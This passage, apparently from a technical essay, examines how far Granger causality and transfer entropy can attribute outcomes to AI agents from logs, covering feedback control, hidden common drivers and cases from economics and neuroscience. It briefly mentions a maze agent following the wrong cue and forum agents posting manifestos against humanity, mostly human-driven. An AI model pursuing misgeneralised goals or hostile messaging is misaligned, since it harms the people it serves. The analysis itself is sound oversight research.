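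The sum runs over all values of s, a and b, and p̄ is that average. Tian, Hou and colleagues (2022) show in *A unified theory of information transfer and causal relation* that this formula has the same form as transfer entropy, with the outcome's past as S. Both are conditional mutual information, but transfer entropy uses observed probabilities, while this formula uses the probabilities under intervention.

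An example from Ay and Polani, adapted here to include an agent, shows that the difference matters. In each of two systems, a scheduler randomly picks "on" or "off" and sends that command to an agent and a backup program, which both always follow it. In the first system, the lamp follows the agent, and the backup has no effect. In the second, the lamp follows the agent when the agent and the backup do the same thing, and is random when they differ. Since they never differ, the two systems produce exactly the same logs.

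Once the backup's action is known, the agent's action does not help predict the lamp, so the conditional mutual information is 0 in both systems. The information flow from the agent, with the backup's action imposed, is 1 bit in the first system and about 0.31 bits in the second. No formula applied to the logs could give both values, because the logs are identical. An analyst would have to make the agent and the backup disagree, or read the code that controls the lamp.

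Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, make the same comparison in a system with known rules. They simulated a row of cells, each on or off. A fixed rule sets every cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. Most of the row soon settles into a repeating background pattern, crossed by small moving patterns called gliders. The researchers then measured the influence of each cell on its neighbour to the right:

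| Measure | Past states of the receiving cell used | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer entropy | 16 | 0.080 |
| Transfer entropy, conditioned on the other neighbour | 16 | 0.193 |
| Transfer entropy, conditioned on the other neighbour | 1 | 0.521 |
| Information flow | (imposed) | 0.523 |

In the background, cells repeat a cycle of at most four steps. Sixteen past states are enough to predict such a cell almost perfectly, so its neighbour provides no further information and the transfer entropy is close to zero. But changing the neighbour would still change the cell, so information flow is about as high in the background as in the gliders. Transfer entropy is high mainly at the gliders, because a cell's own past can't be used to predict a glider's arrival.

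Lizier and Prokopenko conclude that transfer entropy and causal effect measure different things and that both are valid. Transfer entropy measures how much knowing the source can improve an observer's prediction of the destination, while causal effect measures how much the destination would change if someone changed the source. They prefer transfer entropy for studying how a pattern of cells computes something, and recommend intervening where possible to find causes.

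Attributing an outcome to an agent requires showing that the agent caused it, but Granger causality and transfer entropy measure whether the agent's past actions improve predictions based on the outcome's own history. Suppose an agent restarts a server every night at midnight, causing an outage each time. After a few weeks, the record of outages alone predicts the next one, so the restarts add nothing to the prediction and both measures are zero.

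In the third row of the table, the analyst conditions on exactly the direct causes of the cell's next state, and transfer entropy comes within 0.002 bits of the interventional value. Lizier and Prokopenko therefore suggest this version as the next best choice when nobody can intervene. However, the analyst must already know the direct causes, which are often what they are trying to discover. When Lizier and Prokopenko measured transfer over two cells per step without conditioning on the cell in between, they got a clearly positive result, although the rule makes such fast influence impossible. The method also requires the right combinations of events to occur in the data. If a short circuit only ever happens when something else would have started the fire anyway, transfer entropy will not connect it to the fire.

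They also compute the measure separately for each moment. The resulting scores measure how well each action predicted its result, not whether the action was a good choice. In the door game, door A wins 80% of the time, against 50% for a random pick, so choosing A and winning scores log₂(0.8/0.5), or +0.68 bits. Choosing B and losing scores the same, because that result was equally predictable from the choice. Choosing A and losing scores −1.32 bits, even though A was the better choice.

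*Quantifying causal influences* (2012) proposes postulates that any measure of causal strength should satisfy, and argues that transfer entropy, directed information and information flow all fail them on graphs with three or fewer variables.

### The dispute in neuroscience

Neuroscientists have argued about these points for years, and one exchange separates the technical problems from the conceptual ones unusually well. It concerns the statistician John Geweke's version of Granger causality, which divides the influence of one signal on another by frequency and is therefore attractive for studying brain rhythms. Stokes argued in a 2015 doctoral thesis, *Fundamental problems in Granger causality analysis of neuroscience data*, that the estimates could be badly wrong and that even correct values could mislead. Stokes and Patrick Purdon published both criticisms in a 2017 journal article.

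The first concerned the usual practice of fitting the two regressions separately. A few lags that describe the full system perfectly may not describe the variables that remain when one is removed. In the server loop, one lag is enough when the analyst has both series, but the best prediction of capacity from capacity alone uses its entire past. The smaller regression is therefore biased if it uses few lags, and its estimates become erratic if it uses many. In the frequency version, these errors can produce false peaks and even negative values, though the true quantity is never negative.

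Faes, Stramaglia and colleagues (2017), in *On the interpretability and computational reliability of frequency-domain Granger causality*, repeated the simulation of three connected signals 100 times. Fitting the full and smaller models separately gave strong bias with 3 lags and very large variability with 20. When they fitted only the full model and derived the smaller one from it, the estimates closely followed the true values. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2018), in *Solved problems for Granger causality in neuroscience*, got the same result with 10,000 simulated series of 500 observations each. They pointed out that researchers had known about the problem since 2006, and that their own widely used software already avoided it.

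Stokes and Purdon (2017), in *In reply to Faes et al. and Barnett et al*, accepted that a single fit solves the problem and admitted that they had described the software wrongly. They also noted that many analysts still fit two models. This part of the dispute is over, leaving only the practical advice not to fit the regressions separately without checking.

The second criticism held up. Stokes and Purdon had simulated one signal driving another and changed only the receiver's own rhythm, from 10 to 30 to 50 cycles per second. The receiver behaved very differently each time, but the Granger values stayed the same. Faes and colleagues confirmed this and considered it reasonable, because they saw the measure as the share of the receiver's activity that comes from the sender. Multiplying that share by the receiver's total activity at each frequency gives the amount. Barnett, Barrett and Seth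 replied that Granger causality measures directed information flow and was never meant to reveal a mechanism, for which other methods exist. Stokes and Purdon answered that researchers study brains to find mechanisms, and will tend to read "information flow" as a mechanism however it is defined.

Both sides accept the mathematics but disagree about whether a measure with this property is useful, which depends on the question being asked. In the server agent example, if the share of a delay that carries over by itself falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the Granger value from capacity to delay stays at 0.22, because carry-over affects both regressions equally. But adding capacity then has a smaller total effect. With a carry-over of 0.9, one extra unit of capacity shortens the next delay by 0.5, the one after by 0.2, then by 0.08 and so on, for a total of about 0.83. With a carry-over of 0.5, the next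 delay still shortens by 0.5, but the agent's own later responses cancel any further effect, so the total is 0.5. Someone trying to work out how much waiting the agent saved needs that total, so Stokes and Purdon seem to have the stronger argument when the question is attribution. The total can be calculated from the fitted equations, which supports their advice to report the whole model along with the Granger value.

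### From a number in the log to a claim about the agent

An analyst who finds a significant Granger value or transfer entropy from an agent's actions to an outcome may want to conclude that the agent was responsible. An analyst who finds nothing may want to blame the environment. Both conclusions depend on an argument with these premises:

1. The agent's actions vary enough, for reasons unrelated to the rest of the recorded situation, to leave a trace in the outcome.
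2. No hidden common driver, that is, no unrecorded variable, affects both the actions and the outcome.
3. The log is fine enough in time to show which change came first.
4. The agent and its environment behave the same way throughout the record.
5. Influence found in this way reflects the agent's goals.

The first premise, independent variation, matters most when the result is zero. Without it, an action can have a large effect and still add nothing to the prediction. *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy* (Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava, 2026) calculates how much of the effect the Granger measure misses in linear systems. It compares the measure with the response that the same fitted model predicts when the source changes by a typical amount. With two variables and one lag, the Granger measure falls short of that response by a fraction equal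 to the squared correlation between source and receiver.

In the server loop, the predicted response to a typical swing in capacity is c² times the variance of x, or about 0.62 in units of the noise variance. The squared correlation between capacity and delay is about 0.60. Removing that share of the response leaves 0.25, which is the rise in error variance from 1 to 1.25. Conditioning on more variables can only widen the gap between the Granger measure and the predicted response. In brain scans of ten people, the Granger measure was 39.4% below the predicted response when the researchers conditioned on the receiving region alone, and 73.0% below when they added all the other regions. These percentages compare two quantities from one fitted model, and the researchers didn't intervene on anyone's brain. The result is still a problem for anyone reading a log, because adding more of the agent's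 context protects against confounding but also shrinks the measured influence.

The second, third and fourth premises matter most when the result is positive, because a common driver, a coarse clock or a change in behaviour partway through can produce a significant value for actions that had no effect. These problems can also hide real effects.

The first four premises, if true, would support a claim that the agent's actions affected the outcome. The fifth, which links influence to goals, is needed to claim that the agent was pursuing the outcome. Some researchers have proposed such a link, for instance through empowerment, a measure of how much an agent's actions could affect what it later observes. An analyst needs the fifth premise to judge whether the agent was trying to change the reservation, but not to judge whether its upgrade call changed it.

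## Why an agent in good control can look powerless

The economist Nick Rowe, in a blog post that The American Prospect quotes, describes a passenger watching a driver try to hold a constant speed on a hilly road. The accelerator goes up and down, and so does the road, but with a good driver the speed hardly changes. Someone who didn't know how cars work could conclude that the accelerator has no effect on speed.

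An AI agent that keeps an outcome close to a target can leave the same kind of log. The first premise in inferring an agent's effects from a log is that its actions vary for reasons unrelated to the rest of the recorded situation. A good controller's actions may vary a lot, but almost entirely in response to that situation.

### The response drops out of the formula

In the server loop, the prediction error is c·e(t) + u(t+1) without the action and u(t+1) with it, whatever the coefficients are. The Granger value from action to outcome is therefore

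F(x → y) = ln [ 1 + c²·var(e)/var(u) ]

Here c is the action's effect, e is the randomness in the agent's choices and u is the environment's noise. The agent's response, g, does not appear because its contribution to the next outcome, c·g·y(t), depends only on the current outcome, which both regressions already include. The Granger value therefore reflects the random part of the agent's choices but not its steering.

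Suppose another agent controls the temperature of a server room. Each minute it reads y, the number of degrees above the target, and chooses x, the amount of heating, which is negative for cooling. One unit of heating warms the room by one degree (c = 1), 95% of any deviation carries over to the next minute (a = 0.95), and the environment's noise has a variance of 1. With the agent off, the temperature has a variance of 1/(1 − 0.95²), or about 10.26.

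The agent responds with g = −0.95, which cancels exactly the part of the deviation that would have carried over. Its choices also have a small random part with a variance of 0.01. The next deviation is then just e(t) + u(t+1), with a variance of 1.01, so the agent has removed about nine tenths of the variance. Its Granger value is ln 1.01, or about 0.01, and its transfer entropy is half that, 0.005 nats. Changing the agent changes the two right-hand columns in very different ways:

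| Agent | Response g | Variance of its random choices | Variance of the temperature | Granger value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off | – | – | 10.26 | – |
| Ignores the temperature | 0 | 0.01 | 10.36 | 0.01 |
| Steers well | −0.95 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| Steers well but erratically | −0.95 | 1 | 2.00 | 0.69 |
| Steers with no randomness | −0.95 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

An agent that adjusts the heating without looking at the thermometer gets the same value as one that keeps the room's temperature stable. The best controller gets zero. The erratic agent gets a value about 70 times higher than the first two, although it controls the temperature less well.

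A value of 0.01 is also hard to detect. An analyst would need about 800 minutes of this agent's log for an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, compared with about 30 minutes for the agent that rents server capacity. The regression coefficient d still estimates the heating's effect correctly on average, but after 800 minutes its standard error is about 0.35. The standard error for the carry-over is nearly as large, so the analyst could not tell from the log whether the room would have drifted by itself. The policy claim, which compares this agent with no agent, would therefore remain largely unresolved.

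### An agent with no randomness

If the random part is exactly zero, the heating is always −0.95 times the deviation, and the regression has no unique solution. It has to find a carry-over b and an effect d that satisfy b − 0.95·d = 0, and many pairs do:

- Heating warms the room by one degree per unit, and 95% of a deviation carries over (b = 0.95, d = 1).
- Heating does nothing, and the room loses each deviation within a minute by itself (b = 0, d = 0).
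- Heating cools the room by one degree per unit, and deviations tend to reverse (b = −0.95, d = −1).

All three possibilities predict the log equally well, and a longer recording of the same log won't distinguish them. The Granger value of zero means only that the action adds nothing to the prediction. It gives an analyst no reason to prefer the second possibility to the other two.

Engineers face this problem when they try to learn how a machine behaves from data recorded while a controller was running it. *Neural Closed-Loop Identification of Nonlinear Systems with Stability and Generalization Guarantees* (2026) tests several methods on a simulated robot and varies how much the target signal changes. When the target changes little, the controller's response almost entirely determines the robot's input. Methods that fit a model of the robot directly to such data then fail to predict how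 it behaves without the controller, even though the models pass a test of regulation.

A steady policy can also hide faults in the environment. *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) calls damaged mechanisms "dormant faults" when they look statistically normal because the agent's current policy doesn't exercise them. For example, if an airline agent never calls the upgrade tool, its log can't show whether the tool works. The paper's remedy is to run trajectories designed to exercise each mechanism.

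The server room's log contains plenty of information in the other direction, from outcome to action. *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (2026) uses transfer entropy between a system's state and its controller to measure how much information control requires. For the agent that controls the temperature well, the Granger value from temperature to heating is about 4.5 if the regression includes the reading the agent has just acted on. This shows that the agent responds to the temperature, but not that it has any effect on it. If someone disconnected the heater, the value would still be about 4.5, because both regressions include the agent's past actions and so already account for whatever those actions did.

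### A controller whose output correlates with nothing it touches

The problem goes beyond Granger causality. Kennaway (2013), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, simulated a very simple controller with four quantities. P is what the controller perceives and tries to control, R is the value it aims for, O is its output, and D is the disturbance, meaning everything else that affects P. The equations are

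dO/dt = k·(R − P)

P = O + D

The first says that the output keeps rising while P is too low and keeps falling while P is too high. R was fixed at 0, and the disturbance varied smoothly over about a second, while the controller needed only about a hundredth of a second to respond. Over 1,000 simulated seconds, the correlations were:

| Pair | Direct causal link | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Output and perception | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
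| Disturbance and perception | Yes | 0.043 |
| Output and disturbance | No | −0.999 |

Correlations below about 0.05 were indistinguishable from zero in these runs. The directly causally linked pairs therefore show no detectable correlation, while the pair linked only indirectly, through P, is almost perfectly correlated.

A similar pattern could appear in the log of a coding agent that repairs a program's tests as other people's changes break them. The number of failing tests stays near zero whether the agent makes two repairs in an hour or fifty, while the number of repairs closely tracks the number of breakages. An analyst looking for the agent's effects would therefore find a record of other people's changes.

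Patterns like these violate faithfulness, which many methods for inferring causes from data assume. The usual defence is that two causally connected variables could be uncorrelated only if several causal paths between them cancelled exactly. That would be an unlikely coincidence, and if the strength of any path changed even slightly, the paths would no longer cancel.

Kennaway's zero correlation between output and perception doesn't depend on such a coincidence. With R at 0, the perception is proportional to the output's rate of change. The correlation between a quantity and its own rate of change depends on the average of O·dO/dt over the run. Since O·dO/dt is the rate of change of O²/2, its total over the run is

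½·O(end)² − ½·O(start)²

This total stays bounded as long as the output does, so the average shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. This holds for any k and any disturbance that keeps the output bounded. In the simulations, the correlation between output and perception remained zero even when the disturbance was much faster than the controller, and a delay between output and effect made little difference as long as the controller stayed stable.

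A passive system, such as a ball in a bowl, behaves differently. When something pushes the ball, it moves until gravity balances the push, so its position and the restoring force are both proportional to the push. Kennaway's controller uses a source of energy to bring P all the way back to its target, which removes the variation an analyst would need.

The link between output and perception reappears if the log contains the disturbance, because P is exactly O + D, but the log has to contain nearly all of it. When Kennaway left out a part with only a tenth of the disturbance's variance, the correlation between P and the sum of the output and the recorded disturbance fell from 1 to 0.13. The unrecorded part was small compared with the whole disturbance but several times larger than the remaining variation in P. Better control reduces that variation further, so the same omission lowers the correlation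 even more.

Granger causality fails here too. The output is a running total of past errors, so the full history of P already determines it, and adding the output to the regression can't improve the prediction. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) reviews several methods that handle feedback by allowing loops in the causal graph, but these also rely on some form of faithfulness.

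Desai, Parimi and Singh (2026), in *Feedback, condensation and induced confounding*, reach a related result for controllers that accumulate past errors, as Kennaway's does. Such a controller's tuning affects how the system fluctuates but not where it settles. With a thermostat of this kind, the heating valve settles at the opening that balances the room's heat loss, so its position mainly reflects the weather. They also show that an ordinary regression on data from a feedback loop can give an effect the wrong sign.

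Kennaway describes how to find a controller by deliberately disturbing a variable and checking whether it moves. If the disturbance has an obvious physical path to the variable but the variable stays put, something is probably holding it there. Whatever changed to oppose the disturbance may be the controller's output.

### Buiter, Granger and the policy instrument

Economists argued about the same problem in the 1980s. Governments and central banks set policy instruments, such as the money supply, to influence the economy. In *Granger-Causality and Stabilization Policy*, Buiter (1984) built model economies in which the rule for setting the money supply changes how much output varies, even though money does not Granger-cause output.

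Clive Granger replied that the framework was "academic, sterile and quite unrealistic". Real governments, he objected, control their instruments imperfectly, may know things that the public doesn't, and have flawed models of the economy and shifting aims. Buiter (1986), in *Granger-Causality and Policy Ineffectiveness*, answered by adding all of this to the equations as random terms in the policy rule. With a single target and a single instrument, and with the random terms combined into e, the system is

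y(t) = a·y(t−1) + c·x(t) + u(t)

x(t) = g·y(t−1) + e(t)

The instrument affects the target and its setting is partly random, but it still doesn't Granger-cause the target, because in the first equation x(t) acts on y(t) within the same period. The effect of e(t) is therefore already contained in y(t), and knowing x(t) as well doesn't help predict y(t+1). This would be true even if the random part were very large.

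Granger had also objected to effects within the same period. Buiter was willing to accept a delay of one period, but kept the original equation on the grounds that the results "hold for any inside and/or outside lags". (The outside lag is the time from setting the instrument to its first effect.) That claim is easy to check. With a delay of one period, the first equation becomes

y(t) = a·y(t−1) + c·x(t−1) + u(t)

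and substituting the policy rule gives

y(t) = a·y(t−1) + c·g·y(t−2) + c·e(t−1) + u(t)

The target's own past predicts the first two terms. It can't predict c·e(t−1), because e(t−1) hasn't affected any earlier value of y. The instrument's past reveals e(t−1), so the Granger value is ln [ 1 + c²·var(e)/var(u) ], the same as for the server room. So when the effect is delayed and the rule has any randomness, the instrument Granger-causes the target, contrary to Buiter's claim about lags. The claim is correct if the rule has no randomness.

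Buiter's main point still holds. A zero Granger value doesn't show that an instrument is ineffective, since a same-period effect or a rule without randomness can produce a zero. A positive value doesn't show how well a policy rule works either, because g is absent from the formula in the delayed version too. But Buiter goes too far in concluding that Granger tests can't help establish whether policy has any effect. If the effect is delayed, the rule is partly random and there is no hidden driver, a positive value is good evidence that c isn't zero.

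In the rejoinder, Buiter also criticizes Granger's statement in a 1980 paper that only the unpredictable part of a policy variable has any impact. Buiter called this a non sequitur, and the server room example shows why he was right. The predictable part of the agent's heating reduces the temperature's variance from 10.26 to 1, and the unpredictable part then raises it to 1.01. In the next paragraph of the 1980 paper, Granger called controllability "a much deeper property than causality", and Buiter agreed.

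Granger gave a better reply in 1988, which was that any noise in the policy rule removes the objection. White and Pettenuzzo (2010), in *Granger Causality, Exogeneity, Cointegration, and Economic Policy Analysis*, prove that the absence of Granger causality matches the absence of a direct causal effect under two conditions. The recorded past must not fully determine the instrument, and the instrument must be independent of the unrecorded influences on the target, given the rest of the record. They add that "the noisier the better" for learning an instrument's effect, because a rule with very little noise is almost as unhelpful as one with none.

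They also suggest a check that carries over directly to agents. Before testing for effects, one regresses the agent's actions on the information it was responding to. For the agent that rents server capacity, the current delay explains 60% of the variance in its actions. For the agent that steers the server room well, the temperature explains 98.9%, which leaves almost no other variation in its actions from which to estimate their effect.

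A change of policy can reveal the effect even with no randomness. Suppose a developer updates the server room agent, and its response changes from −0.95 to −0.45. Under the old version, none of a deviation carries over to the next minute, and under the new one half of it does. This gives two equations, a − 0.95·c = 0 and a − 0.45·c = 0.5, whose only solution is c = 1 and a = 0.95. This assumes the room itself didn't change at the time of the update.

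### American money and Hong Kong output

If a central bank uses the money supply to keep output steady, the remaining fluctuations are those it failed to foresee. They should therefore be unrelated to anything the bank knew when it acted, including its own changes to that supply. Rodríguez and Rowe (2005), in *Why U.S. Money does not Cause U.S. Output*, see this as the reason economists have found it so hard to show statistically that American money affects American output. They remark that a strong Granger result would be grounds for demanding the Federal Reserve chairman's resignation.

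Their solution was to look at a place that American monetary policy affects but isn't meant to stabilise. Hong Kong keeps its currency at a nearly fixed rate to the US dollar, so the Federal Reserve in effect sets its monetary policy. When the Federal Reserve tightens policy to offset a boom at home, Hong Kong gets the tightening without the boom. American money should then predict output in Hong Kong but not in the United States.

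The same reasoning applies to the server room. Suppose the agent steers without any randomness, and its heating affects a corridor that shares the ducts as much as it affects the room. The corridor has its own independent noise, also with a variance of 1. The Granger value from heating to the room's temperature is 0. From heating to the corridor's temperature it is ln(1 + 0.95²), or about 0.64, because the agent's responses to the room are effectively random changes in heating for the corridor. An analyst who wants to know whether an agent's actions have any effect could therefore look at side effects that the agent doesn't regulate. Applying the corridor result to the room requires assuming that the heating works the same way in both.

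Rodríguez and Rowe tested their prediction on quarterly data from 1986 to 1999, using the American money supply and the main American interest rate as policy instruments. In the models that included both countries' output, the tests with all seven lags gave p-values between 0.60 and 0.94 for American output. For Hong Kong's output, the p-values ranged from below 0.01 to 0.15, depending on the instrument and the specification.

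This is the predicted pattern, but the evidence is weak. The models estimate more than 25 coefficients from about 48 usable quarters, and Rodríguez and Rowe urge caution because of the small sample. Simpler models with one country's output at a time gave mixed results. When these included the interest rate and a time trend, the effect on Hong Kong disappeared, and two of the tests, both limited to the longest lags, showed an effect on the United States.

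Keating and Smith (2018), in *The Optimal Monetary Instrument and the (Mis)Use of Causality Tests*, avoided the shortage of data by simulating an economy, so they also knew the right answer. They fitted a model to American data, with a central bank that sets interest rates, then calculated how households would fare if the bank instead kept some measure of money growing at a constant rate. Households did best when the bank stabilised Divisia money, an index that weights cash and deposits by the services they provide. This gave them a gain equivalent to 0.71% of consumption over the interest-rate rule.

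Next they asked whether Granger tests would have led the central bank to this choice. They simulated 500 records of 200 quarters each under the interest-rate rule and tested each candidate. The median p-values were:

| Candidate instrument | Predicts output | Predicts prices | Value to households compared with the interest-rate rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest rate | 0.000 | 0.000 | – |
| Divisia money | 0.008 | 0.116 | 0.71% gain |
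| Monetary base | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.57% loss |
| Simple sum of cash and deposits | 0.018 | 0.000 | No unique equilibrium |

Only the best instrument fails a test. The simple sum of cash and deposits passes both tests, but a policy based on it would leave the economy without a unique equilibrium, which Keating and Smith count as an infinite loss.

The interest rate passes the tests easily even though the simulated bank uses it to stabilise the economy, so an instrument in active use doesn't always look powerless. The bank adjusts rates gradually and makes random errors, and its control of inflation is far from perfect. The more important result for attribution is that the tests, which all use data from an economy under one policy, gave a poor ranking of what would happen under other policies.

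### What an imperfect agent's trace measures

Most AI agents are much less perfect than the controllers in these examples, so Granger's reply applies to them. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, and when Kraishan ran the same model on the same task repeatedly, the runs often ended in different states. The actions of such agents will often vary enough for the tests to detect their effects, and developers can add more randomness.

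An agent's actions may still vary little at a given decision. For categorical actions, the transfer entropy from an action to the next outcome can't exceed the entropy of the action given the rest of the recorded context. If an airline agent upgrades the cabin in 99% of cases with the same context, that entropy is about 0.08 bits, so the upgrade can't score higher even if it completely determines whether the customer gets the right seat. An agent that made the same decision by coin toss could score up to 1 bit. Ranking the agents by transfer entropy would put the inconsistent one first, although the tool does the same thing for both.

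Any trace of the agent's effect comes from the occasions when it departed from its usual response. Some of these departures will be mistakes, such as forgetting to offer an upgrade, but they still serve as an unplanned experiment. The action's average effect can be estimated from them, either with the coefficient d or by comparing outcomes between the two actions. The Granger value and the transfer entropy depend on that effect, but also on how often the agent departs from its usual response and how noisy its environment is, so they are poor measures of how much the agent contributed.

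An analyst also can't learn much about large departures from small ones. In the server room, the random part of the heating is typically about a tenth of a unit. If the servers shut down above a certain temperature, variations this small may never bring the room near that point, so the analyst would not learn from them how much damage the agent prevents. With the linear equations used here, the effects of small changes can be extrapolated to large ones, but few real environments are linear.

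The departures must also be random with respect to the outcome. An agent might turn down the heating because it has read a forecast of warm weather that isn't in the log. Its choice would look random in the log, but the regression would mix the effect of the heating with that of the weather. In this case, the heating would look weaker than it is.

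## Hidden common drivers

An unrecorded weather forecast can make useful heating look weaker than it is, and an unrecorded signal can make an action that does nothing look powerful. The second premise, that no hidden common driver affects both the actions and the outcome, is meant to rule out both errors.

Suppose an agent reads a company's advertising schedule and, every hour, posts a forecast of visitors to the company's website on a dashboard that nobody looks at. The log contains the forecasts and the visitor numbers but not the schedule. Let z be the effect of the coming hour's advertising, x the forecast and y the number of visitors, all measured from their averages:

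x(t) = z(t) + e(t)

y(t+1) = z(t) + u(t+1)

The signal z has a variance of 1 and takes a new, independent value each hour. The forecast's error e has a variance of 0.01, and the environment's noise u has a variance of 1. The second equation doesn't contain x, so changing the forecast would not affect the environment.

Past visitor numbers don't help predict the next one, so the first regression has an error variance of 2. Adding the forecast, which gives z almost exactly, reduces the error variance to 1.0099. The Granger value is therefore ln(2/1.0099), or about 0.68, and the transfer entropy is half that, 0.34 nats. The server-room agent, which removed nine tenths of the temperature's variance, had a Granger value of 0.01.

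The regression coefficient d was the more reliable measure in the earlier loops, but it also fails here. It is 0.99, which would mean that each extra visitor in the forecast brought about one more real visitor to the site. The Granger value from visitors to forecasts is zero, so the log seems to show a strong influence running only from the agent to the outcome. Collecting more data would make these estimates more precise but would not correct the error.

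Carlstrom and Gamber (1989), in *Why We Don't Know Whether Money Causes Output*, give an everyday example. If people carry umbrellas whenever an accurate forecast predicts rain, umbrellas Granger-cause rain in any record that leaves out air pressure. Granger's original definition avoids this error because it compares predictions that use all the information in the universe, with and without the candidate cause, but a real test can only use recorded data.

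### Money that leads income

Economists long argued about a possible driver of this kind. In the 1960s, Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz found that growth in the American money supply tended to fall before the economy did. The interpretation mattered because, according to Sims (2018), an equation that explained income by current and past money growth implied that steady money growth would eliminate most of the business cycle.

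The economist James Tobin (1969), in *Money and Income*, responded by building two model economies and comparing their timing. Money drives the business cycle in one of them and has no effect on income in the other. Cagan (1989), in *Money-Income Causality*, explains how money can still move first in the second model:

1. Income rises in an expansion, which increases tax revenue and shrinks the government's deficit.
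2. The government therefore issues fewer bonds, and companies' extra borrowing doesn't fully make up for it.
3. People's demand for money depends partly on their financial wealth, so this part of the demand falls.
4. Banks supply whatever money people want, so the money supply turns down before income does.

Tobin (1969) reported that the model without any monetary effect matched Friedman and Schwartz's timing results precisely, while the model based on Friedman's own theory did not. Friedman replied that he had never thought timing was evidence of causation. Cagan considers the first model's assumptions fragile, because the lead disappears if the government's deficit is small, as it was for most of American history.

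Tobin criticized arguments from leads and lags, and a lead is easier to produce than a positive Granger value. If money only reacts to income's own history, it adds no information about future income beyond that history, and a test with enough lags will correctly give zero. Money can pass the Granger test without having any effect only if it contains information about future income that past income doesn't. Buiter treats it as well known that money can Granger-cause real quantities, such as output, that don't respond to the predictable part of monetary policy.

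Carlstrom and Gamber describe how this news could affect the money supply. Households that expect higher incomes borrow now, which pushes up interest rates. A central bank that wants to hold rates steady then expands the money supply. The money supply therefore rises before output does, even though money has no effect on output. The households' expectations play the same role here as the advertising schedule in the forecasting agent example.

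Granger test results depended heavily on which variables economists included. In 1972 Christopher Sims ran the test on American data from after the Second World War. The results agreed with Friedman's view that influence ran only from money to income, according to Econlib's *Biography of Christopher Sims*. In 1980 Sims added an interest rate and found that it accounted for most of the effect previously credited to money. Cagan ran a similar regression on quarterly data from 1951 to 1987. Money was highly significant when he left out the interest rate on short-term company debt, but less so when he included it (p = 0.035).

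If the central bank carries out its policy by setting interest rates, the interest rate is a better record of that policy than money is, and including it hides a real effect. An analyst could then wrongly conclude that the interest rate was the hidden driver and that money had no effect. An analyst of an AI agent could make the same mistake by conditioning on the agent's written plan, since the action may add little to the prediction once the plan is known.

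Carlstrom and Gamber also point out that the added variable may reflect expectations about output imperfectly. Money will then still help predict output, whether or not it has any effect, because it helps correct the errors in that variable. They doubt that anyone could settle the question without controlled experiments by the Federal Reserve, which they consider infeasible.

Cagan was more optimistic because of historical episodes in which the money supply changed for different reasons. In 1914, for example, there was a banking panic, but a 1908 law allowed banks to issue emergency notes. The money supply didn't fall much, and there was no severe contraction. A single hidden driver could not easily produce the same association between money and business across many such episodes. An agent's log may contain similar episodes. If the forecasting agent goes offline for maintenance at times unrelated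 to the advertising schedule, and visitors keep arriving as usual, its forecasts probably weren't bringing them in.

### Common input in the retina

An experiment on the primate retina revealed a common driver. The retina's parasol ganglion cells send visual signals to the brain, and neighbouring cells often fire within a few milliseconds of each other, even in constant light. This synchrony could arise because the cells excite each other or because they share an input.

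*Spatio-temporal correlations and visual signalling in a complete neuronal population* (Pillow, Shlens and colleagues, 2008) recorded 27 retinal ganglion cells at once. It predicted each cell's firing from the light, the cell's own recent firing and, in one version of the model, the recent firing of the other cells. Including the other cells improved the predictions. This is essentially Granger's comparison applied to nerve impulses, and someone who read the fitted links as a wiring diagram would conclude that the cells drive one another.

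Trong and Rieke (2008), in *Origin of correlated activity between parasol retinal ganglion cells*, measured the input that pairs of neighbouring cells received. The inputs were strongly correlated even when the light did not change, and this shared variation caused most of the correlation in the cells' firing. Direct electrical connections between some of the cells contributed much less.

In *Modeling the impact of common noise inputs on the network activity of retinal ganglion cells*, Vidne, Ahmadian and colleagues (2012) then built a model with shared noise and no links between the cells. The model accurately reproduced the firing patterns of more than 250 cells. Models with direct links and models with a shared input can thus both fit recordings of firing, and researchers had to measure the cells' inputs to show which was closer to the truth. The equivalent for an AI agent is a record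 of what it received before it acted.

### Randomising the floor

Researchers can randomize a suspected driver if they control it. In the T-maze of Déletang and colleagues, placing the pill at random showed that agent A was not following the pill, but did not show what it was following instead. Agent A had trained only on the two matching combinations of floor and side, while agent B had trained on all four.

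The researchers suspected that the floor was influencing the agents, so they randomised it too. In 99.6% of runs on one floor type and 98.7% on the other, agent A went to the side that had always been paired with that floor. Agent B did so in 51.5% and 49.7% of runs, about chance, so only agent A was following the floor.

The researchers set the floor themselves, so they didn't need to identify or measure whatever had linked it to the pill, though they did have to think of testing the floor. They note that finding the confounding factor can be much harder than discovering that there is one.

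Testing an agent's effect on an outcome is easier in this respect, because the variable to randomise is known. A developer could replace the forecasting agent's posts with random numbers for a few days. If visitor numbers were no longer related to the posts, the analyst would know that the forecasts had no effect, without learning about the advertising schedule.

### A person behind the agent

In late January 2026, a forum called Moltbook opened for AI agents only. Within days, agents were claiming to be conscious, founding a religion and publishing manifestos against humanity, and screenshots spread around the world. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) tried to establish how much of this came from people. (This is not the Li of the Shapley credit method.) An operator who tells an agent what to post and then promotes the post elsewhere is a common driver of the post and the attention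 it gets, but the public record doesn't contain the instruction.

Li's method uses the timing of posts to detect human involvement. The agents' software wakes them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, to read the forum and perhaps post. A person can prompt an agent at any time, so Li reasoned that human involvement should make posting irregular. Li measured this irregularity with the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the intervals between an agent's posts divided by their mean. Intervals of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2, and intervals of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours give 1.5.

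Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classified the 15.3% below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% above 1.0 as human-influenced. The remaining 29.9% fell in between. Most agents (82%) had fewer than five posts, which was too few to classify.

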